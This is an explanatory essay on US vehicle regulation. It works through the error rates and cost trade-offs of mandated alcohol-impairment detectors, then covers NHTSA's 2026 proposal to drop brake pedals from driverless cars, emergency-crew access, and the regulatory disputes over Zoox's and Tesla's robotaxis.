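NHTSA estimates that a detector with 99.9 per cent accuracy would make "millions to tens of millions" of errors a year, counting both the sober drivers it restricts and the impaired drivers it misses. But Americans make about 227 billion driving trips a year, so a detector that errs on 0.1 per cent of them would make about 227 million errors, which is more than NHTSA's estimate.

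NHTSA does not show how it calculated its range. The range could be right if only about one car in twenty had the device, as might happen in the first year or so, because there would then be about 11 million errors. It could also be right if the detector erred only with people who had drunk something, and those people made about 5 per cent of trips. Or the range may be too low by a factor of ten or more.

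Nearly all of an alcohol detector's errors would affect sober drivers. NHTSA cites an estimate of 127 million episodes of alcohol-impaired driving in 2020, about one trip in 1,800. A detector that is wrong 0.1 per cent of the time would miss 127,000 of these and restrict sober drivers on about 227 million trips. Most of its interventions would be mistaken, as is usual when a hazard is rare.

The same figures give a rough idea of the trade-off between preventing deaths and locking out sober drivers. NHTSA values the deaths that alcohol causes on US roads at $165 billion a year. Dividing the value of the deaths prevented by the number of false lockouts gives the average harm per false lockout at which the device would stop being worthwhile. The table assumes that every car has the device, that it errs equally often with sober and impaired drivers, and that a correct lockout always prevents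 the trip.

| Accuracy | False lockouts a year | Per licensed driver | Lockouts that are correct | Break-even harm per false lockout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 2.3 billion | About 10 a year | 5% | $70 |
| 99.9% | 227 million | About 1 a year | 36% | $730 |
| 99.99% | 23 million | About 1 in 10 years | 85% | $7,300 |

If the device were 99.9 per cent accurate, it could be worth having even though almost two in three lockouts would be wrong, because most of those would leave the driver paying for a taxi or starting late. The case weakens quickly if drunk drivers borrow an older car, or wait ten minutes and succeed at the second attempt. Counting injuries as well as deaths would strengthen it. At 99 per cent accuracy, sober drivers would be locked out of their cars about every five weeks, and the history of the seat-belt interlock suggests the law would not last long.

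The few lockouts that matter most are also hard to see in an average. One driver in a million may be fleeing an attacker or taking a child to hospital. If the harm in that case equals that of a road death, which NHTSA values at about $14 million, it adds about $14 to the average. That is about 2% of $730 but 20% of $70.

These estimates combine data from different years, and the number of impaired trips comes from what people admitted in surveys, so it may be too low. They also assume that every driver is equally easy to judge. A good breath sensor should rarely confuse a sober driver with one at twice the limit, and NHTSA reports that the unacceptable error rates occur around the legal limit. A passive sensor can also pick up other people's breath. The driver most likely to be wrongly locked out is perhaps the sober one taking drunken friends home, and one of those friends could then drive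 another car.

Raising the threshold would spare many drivers near the limit, but Section 24220 requires a blood-alcohol system to detect concentrations "equal to or greater than" that limit. A second test is more promising. If the passive sensor detected alcohol, the car could prompt the driver to blow into a tube before refusing to start. If this cleared 99 in 100 of the sober drivers whom the first sensor had stopped, the 227 million false lockouts would fall to 2.3 million, and the driver with drunken passengers would usually be cleared. NHTSA would have to decide whether the combination still counts as passive, which it probably should, since most drivers would never have to use the tube. The breath test could not clear somebody whom a camera had wrongly flagged as impaired by drugs.

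### A car that is already moving

If a car detects that the driver is impaired before it moves off, NHTSA considers that preventing or limiting its motion is probably effective. A parked car is usually safe, and the driver can sleep in it or call someone. There is no equally simple response if the car detects impairment on the road. NHTSA warns that stopping in a traffic lane could have "significant unintended consequences", such as a collision from behind.

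The car could instead slow gradually, switch on its hazard lights and pull over, but finding a safe place requires much of the technology of a driverless car. Capping the speed is easier and may be reasonable in a town, but a car doing 40 km/h on a motorway at night endangers everyone behind it. These risks favour a strict rule at the start of a journey and a milder one afterwards. But a system that monitors driving has little data before the journey starts, so it would mostly detect impairment when intervention is hardest.

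### Supporters, opponents and the House vote

Mothers Against Drunk Driving, the campaign group that pressed Congress for the law, argues that the delay is causing deaths. It relies on an estimate by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers, that alcohol detection in all cars could prevent more than 9,000 deaths a year. NHTSA counted 12,429 deaths in 2023 in crashes where a driver was at or above the limit. Without waiting for the regulator, the institute has announced that by 2030 its highest safety award will take account of features that address impaired driving and other risky behaviour.

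Opponents call the technology a "kill switch". Their most persistent spokesman, Republican congressman Thomas Massie of Kentucky, asks how drivers could appeal at the roadside if their car wrongly classified them as unfit to drive. In January 2026 the House rejected his amendment to block funding for the requirement.

The campaigners answer that the law gives neither the police nor the government a way to stop anyone's car. The text supports them, because the car's own system makes the decision and Section 24220 does not require a data connection. A manufacturer might still add one, and an attacker could then try to lock many cars at once. NHTSA lists cybersecurity and privacy among the problems it must solve before proposing a rule.

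Massie's question about appeals is harder to answer, even for someone who trusts the government. A driver who fails a police breath test can ask for another and later challenge the result in court, but a driver stranded by a sensor needs a remedy within minutes. The second breath test would provide one for alcohol readings. For emergencies, the car could allow a short journey at low speed and record it, as Grill and Nihlén Fahlquist proposed for alcohol interlocks. The law's word "limit" leaves room for this. To keep drunk drivers from using the exception routinely, the car might allow only one such journey before somebody had to reset it.

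### Cars without a brake pedal

The 1995 US brake standard for cars was written for cars with human drivers and specifies that "the service brakes shall be activated by means of a foot control". On 26 June 2026 NHTSA proposed to apply this requirement only to vehicles with manual driving controls. A driverless car that still has a steering wheel and pedals would still have to meet it. NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Launches Commonsense Updates to Brake Pedal Requirements for AVs* presents the change as removing a pointless barrier to new designs.

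*NHTSA Proposes Amending Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), by the law firm Sidley, is the most detailed public summary of the proposal. On-board systems would have to operate the brakes, so a manufacturer could not rely on a signal that only a remote centre can send. The parking brake would still have to hold the car for five minutes on a 20 per cent slope and stay engaged by purely mechanical means in case the power fails. Brake-failure warnings, which today must be visible to the driver, would have to be visible from every seat, because passengers need them to decide whether to use the car.

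The car would also have to stop within the same distance as before. According to *NHTSA Proposes Updates to Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, that distance is measured from the moment a foot applies force to the pedal, but in a car without a pedal it would be measured from the moment the computer transmits the electronic command to brake.

This test does not measure whether the software decides to brake in time. The standard requires a car to stop from 100 km/h within about 70 metres. If the software recognises a pedestrian one second late, the car travels another 28 metres before it starts braking, and the test does not count that distance. A pedal test also leaves out a driver's hesitation, but the law deals with drivers separately, through licences and traffic offences. According to Sidley, NHTSA acknowledges that the proposal does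 not cover whether a car brakes appropriately in a given situation. The agency is developing performance standards for that, and until they exist it can order recalls of cars whose driving software proves defective.

### Should passengers be able to stop the car?

NHTSA argues against a brake pedal because passengers could use it to interfere with a car that is driving correctly. Jalopnik's *NHTSA's Plan For Autonomous Car Brakes* quotes its concern about "intentional or unintentional misuse by a vehicle passenger". A passenger might rest a foot on the pedal, or stamp on it in fright when another car passes close by, and a sudden stop on a motorway can cause a fatal crash.

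NHTSA nevertheless expects manufacturers to give passengers some way to tell the car to stop, and expects the method to vary by manufacturer, but it does not propose to require one. In a footnote highlighted by The Drive's *Traffic Regulators Vow to Unleash 'Innovation' by Eliminating Robotaxi Brake Pedals*, the agency says it is "taking no position at this time" on how a passenger should direct the car to stop or how the car should respond.

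AAMVA (2026), the association of North American officials who license drivers and register vehicles, objects to this sequence. It wants NHTSA to settle how the passenger's stop control and the car's own braking will work together before removing the pedal, and asks that manual controls take priority in an emergency. The first request is reasonable because if every company designs its own stop control, a frightened passenger may have to look for it, and nobody will have tested whether people unfamiliar with the car can find it in time.

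Manual priority is more debatable, because passengers would sometimes stop the car when it should have kept going. NHTSA's concern is most plausible when the passenger reacts to something that only looks dangerous, and weaker when the software misses a hazard that any passenger could see, such as the cones around a construction zone. Transport Topics (2026) reports that Waymo, the largest US operator of robotaxis, recalled thousands of vehicles and suspended its motorway service after some had driven through construction zones at speed.

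A pedal in the driver's footwell would not have helped that person much. Waymo's cars still have pedals and a steering wheel, but passengers may not sit in the driver's seat. Removing the pedal therefore takes away something most passengers could not reach, and a good stop control in the back would give them more authority over the car than they have now.

WardsAuto's *Paving the Way for Passenger Options in Autonomous Vehicles* compares such a control to the stop or call button in a lift, which lets passengers interrupt the journey without steering or supervising the lift. The comparison works for a passenger who feels ill, but less well for a car in fast traffic, because a lift can stop almost anywhere in its shaft without being hit from behind.

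Railways offer a better model. On many modern trains, pulling the emergency handle alerts the driver, who can postpone the stop until the train has left a tunnel. A robotaxi could likewise treat a press of the button as a request to stop at the first safe place, and brake at once if the passenger keeps pressing. This would be a soft protection against needless stops, because a passenger could still insist if the car was heading for a flooded road.

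### Access for emergency crews

Police officers and firefighters sometimes need to move a car with nobody in it, which a stop button does not let them do. On 8 July 2026, less than two weeks after proposing to drop the pedal, NHTSA wrote to the developers of driverless cars about a "clear pattern" of interference with emergency crews. According to NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department to AV Developers*, cars had driven into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, and failed to respond to flares, smoke and traffic cones. The agency called on companies to focus on the problem immediately and threatened enforcement against those that did not.

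AAMVA argues that human-operated controls have always let emergency crews handle vehicles safely, and that the lack of these controls is most dangerous when the automation has stopped working. The Transportation Trades Department (2026), a federation of US transport unions, cites the July letter as a reason to withdraw the proposal. The federation wants enforceable federal standards for driverless vehicles before companies deploy them, and expects human operators to remain necessary in public transport.

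The evidence about emergency scenes does not fully support the unions' conclusion. Most of the incidents in the letter involved cars that did not recognise where they were, and a pedal would not have helped them do so. AAMVA's narrower point is still valid, because a firefighter who finds a disabled robotaxi blocking a station entrance needs some way to release the brakes and roll it aside. The proposed parking brake, which must hold mechanically without power, would resist this unless the designer provided a release.

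Manufacturers are supplying their own ways for emergency crews to move driverless cars. UA.News' *Tesla seeks confidentiality for NHTSA Cybercab safety response* describes Tesla's guide for crews, who can move the pedal-free Cybercab from its touchscreen after showing identification to a camera in the pillar beside the door. The identification check keeps thieves out, and the procedure may work well for a car that has stopped in the wrong place. But it requires a working camera, screen and battery, which a burning or flooded car may not have. Crews also need to know a different procedure for each make.

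NHTSA had also planned to collect information on driverless cars through a voluntary programme called AV STEP. Participants would have reported data and disclosed some of it publicly, and in return could have received exemptions from vehicle standards. NHTSA withdrew the programme the same day it proposed the brake change. Crowell & Moring report that the agency expected few companies to join because industry groups thought the reporting too burdensome. The National Safety Council, a safety charity, had wanted participation to be compulsory. NHTSA still requires companies to report crashes. But when passengers cannot intervene, the agency has to learn of dangerous behaviour early, and near misses would have revealed it sooner than crashes do.

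Comments on the brake proposal closed on 26 August, after a 30-day extension. The industry's trade association supports the proposal, according to Truck News' *NHTSA proposes removing brake pedal from automated vehicles*. By early December NHTSA had not announced a final rule. In September The Next Web expected one before the end of 2026, while Primary Ignition's *Tesla Cybercab NHTSA Probe Escalates to Sworn Affidavit Demand* (2026) said it was unlikely to take effect before 2028. Until a final rule takes effect, the pedal requirement stands, and a company that wants to sell a car without a brake pedal must get an exemption or argue that the requirement does not apply.

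### Zoox's exemption and Tesla's self-certification

US carmakers certify that their own new models meet federal standards and do not need approval before selling them. NHTSA can investigate afterwards. Amazon's subsidiary Zoox certified its robotaxi in 2022, even though the vehicle has no manual controls. Axios' *Tesla's Cybercab triggers regulatory game of chicken* (2026) reports that NHTSA questioned the certification and that the dispute lasted about two years before Zoox changed course.

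In August 2025 Zoox applied for an exemption from eight standards, including those for brakes, mirrors and windscreen wipers. NHTSA later granted it, reasoning that compliance would prevent Zoox from selling a vehicle at least as safe overall as one that meets every standard. Smart Cities Dive reports that the exemption allows up to 2,500 vehicles a year for two years and lets Zoox charge for rides. Under its conditions, NHTSA authorises where and how the cars may operate, and can widen those authorisations as the technology matures.

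Tesla has certified that its Cybercab, which has no permanently attached steering wheel, pedals or mirrors, complies with every applicable standard, a course that Zoox abandoned. Tesla began commercial service with a small number of Cybercabs in Austin, Texas, on 3 September 2026, and NHTSA opened an investigation the same day. According to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), the investigation covers about 1,000 vehicles and is examining, among other things, how far Tesla relied on treating some standards as inapplicable.

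Two weeks later, according to Primary Ignition, the agency ordered Tesla to answer 21 requests under oath. One concerns the foot control for the brakes. Others concern whether Tesla certified the cars with temporary controls attached and then removed those controls, which could amount to disabling required safety equipment. The order also cites NHTSA's statement in a 2022 rule that further changes to the standards would "likely be necessary" before companies could sell cars operated solely by software.

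Tesla replied by a later deadline of 30 October and asked NHTSA to keep the whole response confidential. Rivers (2026) reports in *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards* that the public version contains no information. NHTSA's chief counsel can refuse the request or require a public version. NHTSA can still read the answers, so confidentiality does not prevent oversight, but it does stop engineers outside Tesla and NHTSA from checking the reasoning on a question where the public has no other safeguard before riding in the car.

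Zoox accepted a cap on the number of its vehicles and needs permission to expand. Tesla faces neither restriction unless NHTSA finds against it, and the agency has not declared that the Cybercab breaches any standard. But the brake standard seems plainly to require a foot control in all cars. Tesla would have to show that this requirement does not cover a car designed to run without a driver, and NHTSA's proposal to add such an exception suggests that none exists yet. If NHTSA adopts the proposal, it will settle at least the brake question for Cybercabs built afterwards. The cars already in Austin have to meet the standard that was in force when Tesla built them.
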